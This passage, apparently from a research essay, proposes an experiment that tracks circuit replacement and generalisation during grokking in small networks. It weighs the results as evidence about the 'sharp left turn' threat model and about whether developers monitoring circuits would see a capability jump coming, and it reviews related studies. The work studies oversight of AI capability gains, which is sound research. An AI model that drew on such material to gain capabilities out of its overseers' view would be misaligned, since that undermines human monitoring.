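The researchers would save a copy of the network every few hundred steps. After training, they would identify the circuit that produces the answers to the training questions, then measure how much worse each saved copy does without it, which is the equivalent of excluded loss. They would also record each copy's accuracy on the training questions, on new questions about the same operations, and on the withheld operations. They should measure accuracy on the withheld operations a second time with the memorizing circuit removed, because leftover memorized answers could hide an ability the network already has. All of this would need many runs from different random starts.

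If accuracy on the withheld operations rises as the new circuit takes over the training answers, and deleting that circuit destroys both abilities, that would be the best result for people who use grokking as a model of the sharp left turn. A single change would have given the network a new way to produce its old answers and the ability to handle new rules. The gain would still be within arithmetic, but the scope objection would be much weaker.

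**Breadth arrives later.** The new circuit might take over the training answers by step 20,000, for example, while accuracy on the withheld operations improves only at step 60,000. The network would then need something besides replacement to produce the broad gain, perhaps a better way to infer the operation from the examples. If the same delay occurred in larger systems, it would be encouraging for safety, because developers who monitored the circuits would notice the replacement before the broad gain.

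The network might use the new circuit to answer new questions about the operations it trained on, but stay at chance on operations withheld from training. This would show that a complete circuit replacement can leave a network as narrow as before, as the scope objection would predict. The researchers would have to show that a network trained on more operations can learn the withheld ones from examples. Otherwise, the network might have failed only because the test was too hard.

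### Studies close to this design

The Markov chain experiment comes closest. Gibson and colleagues withheld whole chains from training, and measured the internal circuits and the loss on unseen chains throughout. When the number of training chains was above the lower threshold, models began to generalize to unseen chains as the new circuit formed, but below it they never did. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In 64 runs with 94 chains, some formed the induction head early, while others still hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

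The main difference from the proposed experiment is that the induction head replaces symbol counting, not memorized answers. In the middle range of the table, memorization comes last, so this replacement runs in the opposite direction from grokking. It is also a good example of a lapsed assurance. A developer who tested such a network soon after the sudden improvement would find that it predicts unseen chains about as well as possible. Later, its predictions on unseen chains would be worse, although its predictions on the training chains would be even better. The general method lasts longer when there are more chains to memorize. The researchers estimate that a network trained on 4,000 chains would keep it about four times as long as one trained on 1,000.

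He, Doshi and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic operations and tracked their accuracy on withheld operations during training. They also looked inside the networks and found that those that could handle new operations arranged pairs of numbers in a circle of circles, a pattern that broke down in networks trained on fewer operations. This comparison between networks doesn't show when the pattern appeared in any one of them. The six-layer network trained on 256 operations would be the most interesting to examine throughout training, because it gained the ability to solve new operations and then lost it.

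Todd and colleagues withheld three eight-element groups from training, and the finished network was nearly perfect on them. It failed almost completely on unseen facts from operations that follow no rules, as one would expect. During training, they saw copying appear suddenly, while the ability to eliminate wrong answers improved more gradually. But they reported accuracy on the withheld groups only for the finished network. Testing earlier saved copies of the network on those groups would show which skill let the network handle new groups, and whether that ability came suddenly.

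Xu's networks can't be used this way because they have a separate output layer for each operation and no way to receive a new operation.

There is much less evidence from large models. On one family of programming problems, Sun and colleagues saw performance jump suddenly, then eventually collapse as training continued. They didn't look for the circuits behind either change, and finding them in a model with billions of weights would be far harder than in a two-layer transformer.
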